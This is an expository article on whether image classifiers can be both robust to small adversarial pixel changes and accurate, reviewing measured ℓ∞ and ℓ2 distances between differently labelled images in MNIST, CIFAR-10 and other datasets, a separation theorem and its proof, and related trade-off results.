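# Class separation in real image datasets as evidence that robust, accurate classifiers exist

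## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and the argument from class separation

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The most accurate ones are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters) set by training on labelled pictures. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a slight, deliberately chosen change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make such a network give a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Some training methods make networks resist these changes, but the resulting networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Researchers disagree about whether the task makes this loss of accuracy unavoidable for any classifier that resists such changes, or whether the loss comes from current training methods.

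Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attributed the trade-off to how classifiers are trained. In MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and two other standard datasets, they found that the distance between images with different labels is several times the size of the changes an attacker may make in the usual experiments. They argued from this that a robust and accurate classifier should exist.

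### Distance, radius and two kinds of accuracy

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. One can therefore treat the photograph as a point in a space with 3,072 axes, called pixel space, and measure its distance from another photograph.

Most of this work uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between two images in any single pixel value. For example, if two images have only three values each, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and (0.22, 0.47, 0.90), the differences are 0.02, 0.03 and 0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.03. The number of values that differ does not affect the result. Two photographs that differ slightly at every pixel are therefore close, while two that are identical except at one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at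 distance 1, the largest possible.

The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the same way. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives 8/255, or about 0.031, as the most common choice for CIFAR images. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8. A value of 100, for example, could become anything from 92 to 108.

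Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the radius. Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly, but for six of those nine, some allowed change produces a wrong label. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 30%. An image that the classifier mislabels without any change counts as an error in both measures, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

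Yang and colleagues use the word "astuteness" for robust accuracy. For a classifier g and a distribution μ of images x with labels y, they define it as

Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼μ [ g(x′) = y for all x′ within distance ε of x ].

They use "robust" for a weaker property: the label g(x′) stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of x, whether or not it is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is therefore robust everywhere, but has only 10% accuracy on a test set with ten equally large classes. The dispute is about classifiers that are both robust and correct on nearly all images.

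Robust accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can try every allowed change to a photograph. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that exact verification is in general computationally intractable. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches within the radius for a change that makes the classifier wrong, and count the images on which the attack fails. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed on some of those images.

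### The loss of clean accuracy

The standard way to obtain a robust network is adversarial training. At each step, the program searches for the allowed changes to the current training images that most increase the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered images. Yang and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with and without this procedure. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.81% to 83.51% and raised robust accuracy at radius 0.031 from 0% to only 43.51%.

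More training data may not remove this trade-off. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on few images, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and on the full datasets adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy than standard training. They concluded that the loss "may in fact be an inevitable consequence" of clean and robust accuracy being different goals. They supported this with artificial two-class data on which robust accuracy must fall towards zero as clean accuracy nears 100%, even with unlimited examples.

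Yang and colleagues also place Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, among those who think a trade-off inevitable. Their results are narrower than that. They split the robust error (one minus robust accuracy) into two parts,

robust error = natural error + boundary error,

where the natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels, and the boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where its answer changes from one label to another. They then built a training method, TRADES, with an adjustable weight on the boundary part. As they raised the weight, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose and clean accuracy fell at every setting they tried. On MNIST clean accuracy hardly moved.

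Their proof that robustness and accuracy can conflict uses a toy example. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate from one stripe to the next. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural error, but its robust error is 100%, since every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attacker, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The conflict arises because the stripes touch. If gaps wider than 2ε separated them, a classifier with its boundaries in the middle of the gaps would have zero natural and robust error. The example therefore proves that some data force a trade-off, but leaves open whether photographs of cats and trucks do.

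### The argument from separation

The threshold is 2ε rather than ε because an attacker can move either of two images. In the example of one-value images with ε = 0.031, if a "cat" is at 0.50 and a "dog" is at 0.55, the attacker can move both to 0.525. Any label a classifier gives to 0.525 is wrong for one of them, so no classifier can be robustly right on both. Such images form a conflicting pair. If the dog is at 0.712 instead, the attacker can raise the cat only to 0.531 and lower the dog only to 0.681, which leaves ample room for a boundary between them. Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated when they lie at least 2r apart, so a dataset has no conflicting pairs if its classes are r-separated for some r larger than ε.

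Their argument runs in four steps.

1. In the standard datasets, images with different labels lie more than 2ε apart. In CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance is 0.212, against a 2ε of about 0.062.
2. The images in a dataset represent the distribution behind it. The classes as wholes, including all the pictures that nobody happened to collect, are therefore also more than 2ε apart.
3. If classes lie at least 2r apart, there is a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at radius r. One can derive it from a function that is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near each image its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.
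4. Hence a robust and accurate classifier exists for these tasks, and the trade-off comes from current training methods.

Step 1 is a measurement, and it holds after excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from two of the four datasets. Step 3 is a theorem. The argument depends mainly on step 2, the assumption that the separation measured in the datasets also holds for the full distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the support of a distribution (every image it can produce), whereas they measured finite samples. They also offer a weaker conclusion that doesn't need the assumption. Even if the full classes do come close to each other somewhere, the close images are so rare that none appeared in the test sets, and one may still expect high robust accuracy on those test sets.

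Step 4 combines two claims, that a robust and accurate classifier exists and that training methods cause the trade-off. The first follows from the first three steps, but the second does not, because ruling out overlapping classes leaves several other possible causes. Yang and colleagues support the second claim separately, with experiments in which robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and in which a standard remedy for that problem narrowed the gap.

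Human vision provides a second argument that robust, accurate classifiers exist. People label these datasets, and small pixel changes do not seem to mislead them. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) take this as proof that high robust accuracy is possible. Tsipras and colleagues had already objected that there is no concrete evidence that people are perfect robust classifiers, since people often score far from perfectly on vision benchmarks.

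### Existing, being representable, being learnable

Both are arguments only that an accurate and robust rule exists among all the possible rules for labelling points in pixel space. The rule in Yang and colleagues' proof compares a picture with every image that each class could contain. Nobody has all those images, and the proof does not require anyone to have them.

Even if a robust, accurate classifier exists, a network of practical size may not be able to represent it. Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the test images included in the training data, and these networks reached almost perfect robust accuracy on three of the datasets. This shows that a network of normal size can be robust and accurate on a given finite set of images, but it doesn't show that the network will be robust and accurate on other images. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization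 in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that the number of parameters needed for a finite, separated set grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of images times the number of pixel values. To be robust on all images of two separated classes, however, a network may need a number of parameters exponential in the number of pixel values.

A family of classifiers that is too simple can also produce a trade-off that richer families avoid. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems without limiting the complexity of the classifiers. They compared robust classifiers with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs, and proved that the two differ by at most an amount of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. This difference is a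 distance between decision regions, so it does not translate directly into a percentage of misclassified images.

Then there is learnability, the claim that a training method can arrive at the right network from the data and computing power at hand. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable:

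- no robust classifier exists;
- finding one takes too much training data;
- the data suffice, but the computation is intractable;
- nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet.

Only the first of these conflicts with the argument from separation. Prach and Lampert make the same point with a constructed family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learning method can classify robustly at a rate appreciably better than chance without an exponential amount of data. Li and colleagues add an obstacle missing from Bubeck and colleagues' list, the size of the network.

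Researchers who agree that the classes are separated can still disagree about what causes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute it to current methods. Li and colleagues accept that the classes are separated and that a robust classifier therefore exists. They conjecture that poor robust accuracy on test images comes from limits on what networks of practical size can express, and is "not due to limitations of existing algorithms".

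The cause of the trade-off is still unsettled. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as hard to handle and lists Tsipras and colleagues' explanation among the current ones. Some evidence suggests that the training recipe causes at least part of the loss in clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) took the CIFAR-10 training images nearest the decision boundary, those whose predicted label flips under a perturbation a tenth of the usual size, and varied how strongly adversarial training perturbed them. Robust accuracy barely changed, while a suitably reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Some of the loss therefore seems unnecessary for robustness, but the experiment does not show how much of the ten-point gap on CIFAR-10 could be avoided.

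## Measured distances between differently labelled images

Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet. The latter takes photographs from some of the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of web images, and groups them into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "cat". For every training and test image, they computed the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. They used an exact search because an approximate one can miss the closest pair and make the classes seem farther apart than they are. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so its training set contains about 1.1 billion differently labelled pairs.

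For each dataset, the table gives the smallest of these distances and the mean over all images of the distance to the closest differently labelled image.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest, training to training | Smallest, test to training | Mean, training to training | Mean, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
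| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

In every row the smallest distance exceeds 2ε, so there are no conflicting pairs. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart, or 54 of the 255 steps between black and white. An attacker who may change each value by 8 steps can bring the two images 16 steps closer, leaving them 38 steps apart. The theorem's r is 27/255 here, more than three times the attack radius of 8/255. The closest pair in SVHN is only 24 steps apart, so an attack radius of 12/255 would be enough to make the two images identical.

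Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical attack radius. This fits MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the ratios are 7.4, 6.8 and 3.0. In Restricted ImageNet the ratio is 36 because the attack radius is only 0.005, little more than one step in 8-bit pixel intensity. With a radius of 8/255, it would be 5.7. Dividing by twice the attack radius instead would halve all these ratios, reducing the one for SVHN to 1.5.

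The margin for MNIST also depends on the perturbation radius. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) lists both 0.1 and 0.3 as usual radii. At 0.3, differently labelled images must be more than 0.6 apart. The smallest distance, 0.737, is still sufficient, but it is only 1.2 times the required distance, compared with 3.7 times at 0.1.

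The means are well above the minima, so the closest pairs are unusual. Test images have almost the same mean distance as training images, as expected if both come from the same source. Their higher minimum does not imply that they are better separated, because the test sets are smaller and so less likely to contain a very close pair.

Yang and colleagues do not report distances between test images, so two differently labelled test images could lie within 2ε of each other. Such pairs are probably rare, because networks that they trained on the test images resisted the attack on 99.99% of those images in CIFAR-10 and 99.90% in SVHN, although the attack may have missed some changes that would have fooled the networks.

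### The images removed before measuring

Yang and colleagues excluded a few images from the training sets of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. One SVHN photograph appears twice, once labelled "1" and once labelled "5". Another close pair is a "5" and an image obviously mislabelled as "1". Yang and colleagues removed both copies of the duplicated photograph and one very noisy image, three images out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. Yang and colleagues removed these three pairs and two very noisy images, eight images out of 257,748.

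Without the removals, the smallest distance in both datasets would be 0, because each contains identical images with different labels, and neither dataset would be r-separated for any r above 0. The removals are reasonable, since the same photograph cannot show both a 1 and a 5. However, a minimum depends on a single pair, and removing the closest pair from any dataset will usually raise it. The researchers measured the values 0.094 and 0.180 after inspecting the data and removing the worst cases. A new sample from the same source would probably contain labelling mistakes too.

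The removals barely change the achievable accuracy. A classifier that got all three SVHN images wrong would lose 0.004 percentage points of training accuracy. But the removals matter for the claim that a perfect classifier exists, because a single image with two labels makes that impossible even without an attacker.

### Repeated pictures in CIFAR

In CIFAR-10, the problem is instead that many test images also appear in the training set in slightly altered form. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network and used its internal representations to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. They also searched for duplicates within the test set. They found a duplicate in the training or test set for 3.3% of the test images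 in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot, with a change of colour, position or scale. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a higher count for CIFAR-10, about 800 images or 8% of the test set, under a stricter rule for excluding similar images.

The ℓ∞ distance detects such repeats poorly. Shifting a photograph by one pixel moves every sharp edge, and where black meets white the values change by up to 1. A photograph and its shifted copy can therefore be farther apart than a photograph of a cat and one of a truck. The CIFAR-10 minimum implies only that any repeated pictures either have the same label or differ by at least 54 steps in some value.

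Test images and their duplicates in the training set probably have the same labels. Barz and Denzler tested a standard network on the duplicated test images, and it misclassified none of those in CIFAR-10, compared with 5.3% of the whole test set. A network that had memorised a training copy with a different label would probably have misclassified the test image. On CIFAR-100, the network misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated images, so some of their labels may conflict.

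Some test images are altered copies of training images, which slightly weakens the test-to-training measurement. That measurement is meant to show how far unseen images lie from other classes, and these copies are not really unseen. They make up between 3% and 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

### Shares of images and shares of pairs

A few wrong labels can determine the minimum distance, but they barely affect a percentile. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had earlier computed the ℓ∞ distance such that 95% of images are at least that far from the closest image of another class. It is 0.980 for MNIST and 0.392 for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 value is about six times 2ε at the usual radius. This statistic does not constrain the other 5% of images, so the minimum is still needed.

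Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, counted the differently labelled pairs of training images that are incompatible with a given Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function may change. For example, if a function must output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the closest cat and dog are 0.212 apart, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 1/0.212, or about 4.7. Lassance and colleagues found that a constant applied to the whole space has to be large, for example above 4, for the function to fit all the training labels.

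They then restricted the requirement to a neighbourhood of each image. The number of differently labelled pairs closer than a distance d drops very fast as d shrinks, and they call it negligible at d = 0.3. This corresponds to a radius of 0.15, nearly five times the usual CIFAR radius. But they mean a negligible share of a very large number of pairs. One in a million of the CIFAR-10 training pairs would be more than a thousand pairs, which could involve about two thousand images.

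### Other datasets

Later measurements cover more datasets, some of which have much smaller gaps between classes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the ℓ∞ measurements in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* and added CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Risse and colleagues covered Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They mostly used subsets of 10,000 images, with duplicates and corrupted images removed.

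The next table also gives the ℓ2 (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Park and colleagues' figures are for pairs of training images.

| Dataset | Values per image | Smallest ℓ∞ | Smallest ℓ2 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.737 | 2.40 | Park and colleagues |
| MNIST, 10,000 images | 784 | 0.88 | 3.03 | Risse and colleagues |
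| Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 images | 784 | 0.36 | 2.00 | Risse and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.211 | 2.83 | Park and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | 3,072 | 0.27 | 3.61 | Risse and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 0.067 | 0 | Park and colleagues |
| Traffic signs, 10,000 images | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.90 | Risse and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, 98,139 images | 12,288 | 0.27 | 5.24 | Risse and colleagues |
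| STL-10 | 27,648 | 0.369 | 15.25 | Park and colleagues |

CIFAR-100 is the hardest case for the argument from separation. Its smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images is 0.067, or 17 steps of 1/255. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can move each image 8 steps, which leaves a gap of one step. For example, if a pixel value were 100 in one image of the closest pair and 117 in the other, the attacker could change them to 108 and 109. A robust classifier could still exist, but its boundary would have to pass between those two neighbouring values.

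Even this narrow ℓ∞ margin was most likely calculated without pairs of identical images. The smallest ℓ2 distance between differently labelled images in CIFAR-100 is 0, both within the training set and between test and training images, so some identical images carry different labels. Those pairs are also at ℓ∞ distance 0, so a nonzero ℓ∞ minimum cannot describe the complete dataset. Park and colleagues do not explain the difference.

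The traffic signs are almost as close, and their minimum distance of 0.07 was measured on a subset. In CIFAR-10, the minimum is 0.27 for 10,000 images and 0.212 for the whole training set. If the traffic-sign minimum fell in the same proportion, it would be about 0.055, which is less than the 0.063 that an attacker can close by perturbing both images by 8/255. At 4/255, the radius for which Risse and colleagues show a robust traffic-sign network, the classes would still be separated.

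Risse and colleagues state that any classifier must trade accuracy for robustness on CIFAR-10 once the radius reaches about 0.25, because an attacker can then turn an image of one class into an image of another. The threshold is actually half as large, or 0.106 with the full training set, because an attacker can perturb both images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport (2019)* reports that the lowest possible robust error, computed from samples, is zero for CIFAR-10 up to a radius of about 0.2.

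### How the norm and the resolution change the answer

Whether two images are close depends on the norm, the rule for combining pixel differences into one distance. Changing one value of a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1, the largest possible change in ℓ∞, gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1, about a third of the smallest ℓ2 distance between images from different classes. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.05, a small change in ℓ∞, gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.77, almost equal to that minimum.

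Attacks should therefore be compared with distances in their own norm. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by 8/255 cannot make the closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 images identical, because at least one value differs by 54 steps of 1/255 and the attacker can close only 16 of them, even by changing both images. The ℓ2 distances alone don't rule this out, since the attack moves each image by 1.74 in ℓ2, and two such moves add up to 3.48, more than the smallest ℓ2 distance of 2.83. For attacks limited in ℓ2, the classes are separated by a wide margin at the radii Risse and colleagues mention, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

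The ℓ∞ distance also depends heavily on contrast. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Risse and colleagues observe that turning one digit into another almost always requires flipping at least one pixel completely. The large distances in MNIST therefore owe much to the format of its images. Two photographs whose pixel values all lie between 0.10 and 0.17 cannot be more than 0.07 apart, whatever they show. Low contrast may be why the street photographs in SVHN and the traffic signs lie so close together.

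Resolution affects the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms differently. Enlarging two images by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block doubles their ℓ2 distance but leaves their ℓ∞ distance unchanged. This is part of the reason ℓ2 distances are so much larger in STL-10 than in CIFAR-10. Shrinking images by averaging blocks of pixels can lower the ℓ∞ distance but never raise it, because the difference between two averages cannot exceed the largest difference between corresponding pixels. If two images differ by 1 at a single pixel, averaging over blocks of four pixels reduces their ℓ∞ distance from 1 to 0.25.

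Yang and colleagues reduced the Restricted ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels for their networks. If they measured distances at that size, the full-size photographs are probably at least as far apart. Park and colleagues found larger minima for the same dataset, 0.235 within the training set and 0.271 between test and training images, compared with Yang and colleagues' 0.180 and 0.224. Larger images or a longer list of excluded images could explain the difference.

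### Separated classes that are not clusters

Two classes can be separated even if neither forms a compact group. Park and colleagues also measured distances within classes and found that in every dataset the largest ℓ∞ distance between two images with the same label was 1, the maximum. They then tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of its nearest training image. Using ℓ∞ distance, it correctly labelled 78.92% of test images in MNIST, 18.23% in CIFAR-10 and 4.53% in CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues ran a control with consistent results, in which assigning the labels at random hardly changed the mean distances.

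Park and colleagues proved that the nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors if every class is narrower than the gaps between classes. Since none of the datasets has this property, they concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in pixel space. That does not follow, because the property is sufficient for the nearest-neighbour classifier to succeed, but other classifiers can succeed without it. An ordinary network that they trained on CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 92.87% of the unmodified test images from the same pixels. The network had no robust accuracy, so it does not settle whether a classifier can be both robust and accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier's failure does not settle this either. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured are real, but pixel distance to the training images is a poor way to predict a new image's class.

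## Why separation guarantees a robust and accurate classifier

Yang and colleagues construct the classifier in their theorem from pixel distances to the complete classes. Nearest-neighbour classification uses pixel distances to the training images instead, and labels only 18% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

### The construction and the proof

Yang and colleagues assume that every possible image has one correct label, so the classes do not overlap. The distance from a picture x to a class is the distance from x to the closest member of that class. If the classes lie at least 2r apart, each class i gets the score

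f(x)ᵢ = dist(x, class i) / r,

and the classifier g gives x the label with the smallest score. For CIFAR-10 there would be ten scores. A photograph of a cat has a score of 0 for "cat" and positive scores for the other nine classes.

The theorem states that f is locally Lipschitz and that g has perfect robust accuracy at radius r. A function with one output per class is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if, for every x′ within distance r of x and every class i,

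|f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ| ≤ L · dist(x, x′).

Here L is 1/r, so moving an image by a distance r changes each score by at most 1, and moving it by r/2 changes each by at most 1/2.

The proof has three steps.

1. **The scores change slowly.** Let z be the member of class i closest to x′. Going from x to z by way of x′ cannot be shorter than going directly, so x is at most dist(x, x′) farther from the class than x′ is. The same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The two distances to the class therefore differ by at most dist(x, x′), and dividing by r gives the Lipschitz condition with L = 1/r.
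2. **The correct class starts with a lead of 2.** If x belongs to class y, its score for y is 0. Every member of any other class j is at least 2r away, so the score for j is at least 2r/r = 2.
3. **An attack cannot reverse the lead.** If the attacker moves x to x′ by at most r, each score changes by at most 1. The score for y rises to at most 1, and the score for j falls to at least 1. Hence f(x′)ⱼ ≥ f(x)ⱼ − 1 ≥ f(x)ᵧ + 1 ≥ f(x′)ᵧ, and no class has a smaller score than the correct one.

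Step 3 applies to any function whose scores have this lead and this limit on steepness, so a trained network could have the same guarantee without computing distances to whole classes. Step 1 doesn't require x′ to be close to x, so this f satisfies the limit everywhere, not only near the images.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, class A is the interval from 0 to 1, and class B is the interval from 3 to 4. The classes are 2 apart, so r = 1 and the scores are the distances to the two intervals.

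| Input | Score for A | Score for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | B |

The point 1 keeps its label if an attacker moves it to 1.9, but the scores tie if the attacker moves it to 2. The inequalities in step 3 allow a tie because they show only that no other score is smaller. Yang and colleagues overlook this case in their proof.

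No classifier can avoid the problem at radius exactly r, because the points 1 and 3 are then a conflicting pair. If the data consist of only these two points, equally likely, robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The guarantee therefore holds in general only for radii below r. Huster and colleagues had proved a version for two-class datasets that states the inequalities correctly. If differently labelled points are more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them correctly under every change smaller than c/2.

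The tie does not matter at the usual attack radii. In CIFAR-10, r is 27/255 and ε is 8/255. If the measured separation held for the full classes, an attack could raise the correct class's score to at most 8/27, or 0.30, and lower the other scores to no less than 1.70.

### Earlier work on Lipschitz classifiers

The link between steepness and robustness is older than adversarial training. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, used Lipschitz functions to classify points in any space with a distance, and interpreted the inverse of the Lipschitz constant as a margin, the width of the gap that the function leaves between the classes. In the construction above, this inverse is r. They also showed that the nearest-neighbour classifier and the support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, are special cases of their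 Lipschitz classifier.

Hein and Andriushchenko applied similar reasoning to adversarial examples in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). A classifier's label cannot change until the winning class loses its lead in score, so dividing that lead by the fastest rate at which it can shrink near x gives a distance within which the label cannot change. In the theorem, the lead is at least 2. Each of the two scores can change at a rate of at most 1/r, so the lead shrinks at a rate of at most 2/r, and the distance is 2 ÷ (2/r) = r.

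They also explained that a classifier's steepness near each image matters more than its steepness over the whole space. An ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes would determine the global Lipschitz constant, even though they occur where there are no images to attack.

### The converse

Perfect robust accuracy also implies separation. If a cat image and a dog image are at most 2ε apart, their pixel-by-pixel average is within ε of both, so a classifier would have to label it both cat and dog to be robust on the pair. Therefore, if a classifier is correct on every image in a set under every change of up to ε, all differently labelled images in the set are more than 2ε apart.

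If the classifier's steepness doesn't matter, there is an even simpler proof than the theorem's that separation guarantees a robust and accurate classifier. When all differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart, no image lies within ε of two classes. A classifier can then label every image within ε of a cat "cat", every image within ε of a dog "dog", and the rest arbitrarily.

For a finite set of images, a perfectly robust and accurate classifier at radius ε exists exactly when there are no conflicting pairs. For a full distribution, the equivalence holds up to details about ties and images that have probability zero. By the theorem, the classifier can also come from a function that changes gradually. Because of the equivalence, a perfect classifier is no more likely to exist than the full classes are to be separated. The evidence for both is the measured distances, together with the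 assumption that they represent all possible images.

The converse depends on the average being a possible input. This holds for photographs if fractional pixel values are allowed, but not for data whose features can only be 0 or 1. Any two different inputs in such data are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so an attacker with a radius below 1 cannot change anything.

### The best classifier when classes overlap

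The midpoint argument also applies to classifiers that are robust on only some images. Any two images that such a classifier labels robustly and differently must be at least 2r apart. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) used this to define the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r for any given distribution, including one with overlapping classes. It assigns each class a region of the input space, keeps the regions at least 2r apart, and chooses them so that a new input is as likely as possible to fall in the region of its own class. It then gives each region's label to every point within r of that region. If the classes are already 2r apart, the regions are the classes themselves, and the classifier in the theorem achieves the highest possible robust accuracy.

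The 2019 paper also gives a method, adversarial pruning, for approximating this classifier from a sample. It removes as few training examples as possible so that those left with different labels are at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. A fast algorithm finds the smallest set to remove when there are two classes. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast in all cases), but a simple procedure removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. In experiments with nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests, pruning consistently improved robustness and outperformed adversarial training on several datasets. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020), Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri characterised when training on pruned data leads to the r-optimal classifier as the sample grows.

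When Yang and colleagues proposed pruning, they wrote that one "clearly cannot hope for such separation in most real datasets". They were concerned mainly with methods suited to dense data with few features. But on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, pruning would remove no examples.

### Whole classes and finite samples

The classifier in the theorem would be the same as the nearest-neighbour classifier if we knew every member of every class, but the two differ on a finite sample. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the sample contains only 0.2 from class A and 3.1 from class B. The nearest-neighbour classifier then changes its label at 1.65, halfway between them. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point 1 to 1.7, a change of 0.7, whereas the classifier in the theorem resists every change smaller than 1.

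The theorem applies directly to the CIFAR-10 training set if its 50,000 images are treated as the complete classes. The resulting nearest-neighbour classifier labels every training image correctly under any change smaller than 0.106, more than three times the usual radius, but it gets only 18% of the test images right. Huster and colleagues warned that their own construction would probably generalise poorly too. A guarantee for the images in a sample therefore implies almost nothing about new images unless the sample represents the classes very closely.

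### A distribution that escapes the theorem

Tsipras and colleagues had argued for an inevitable trade-off using an artificial two-class distribution. Their distribution does not contradict the theorem, because its classes are not separated. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p (for example 95%) and −y otherwise;
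- d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. The average is then centred on the wrong side, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. The strong feature takes the values ±1, so a change of 0.06 does not affect its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

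Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p) at any radius of 2η or more. With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The bound holds because attacked inputs resemble certain unattacked ones. The strong feature is correct for 95% of inputs. After an attack on one of these, the strong feature still points to the true class, but the weak features follow the distribution of the other class. Unattacked inputs from the other class look exactly like this in the 5% of cases where their strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, and so on at most a fifth of these unusual ones. It must therefore misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that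 resemble them, which leaves at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, correct. The attacked versions of the unusual inputs cannot raise this limit, because the mistakes needed to classify them correctly lower clean accuracy by more than they raise robust accuracy.

Two properties of the distribution together prevent separation. The strong feature sometimes does not match the label, so it does not divide the classes. If it always matched, the classes would be 2 apart in this feature alone, and a perfect classifier would exist for every radius below 1. The Gaussian features have unbounded support, so they can take any value under either label. Every input possible for one class is therefore possible for the other, and the distance between the classes is 0.

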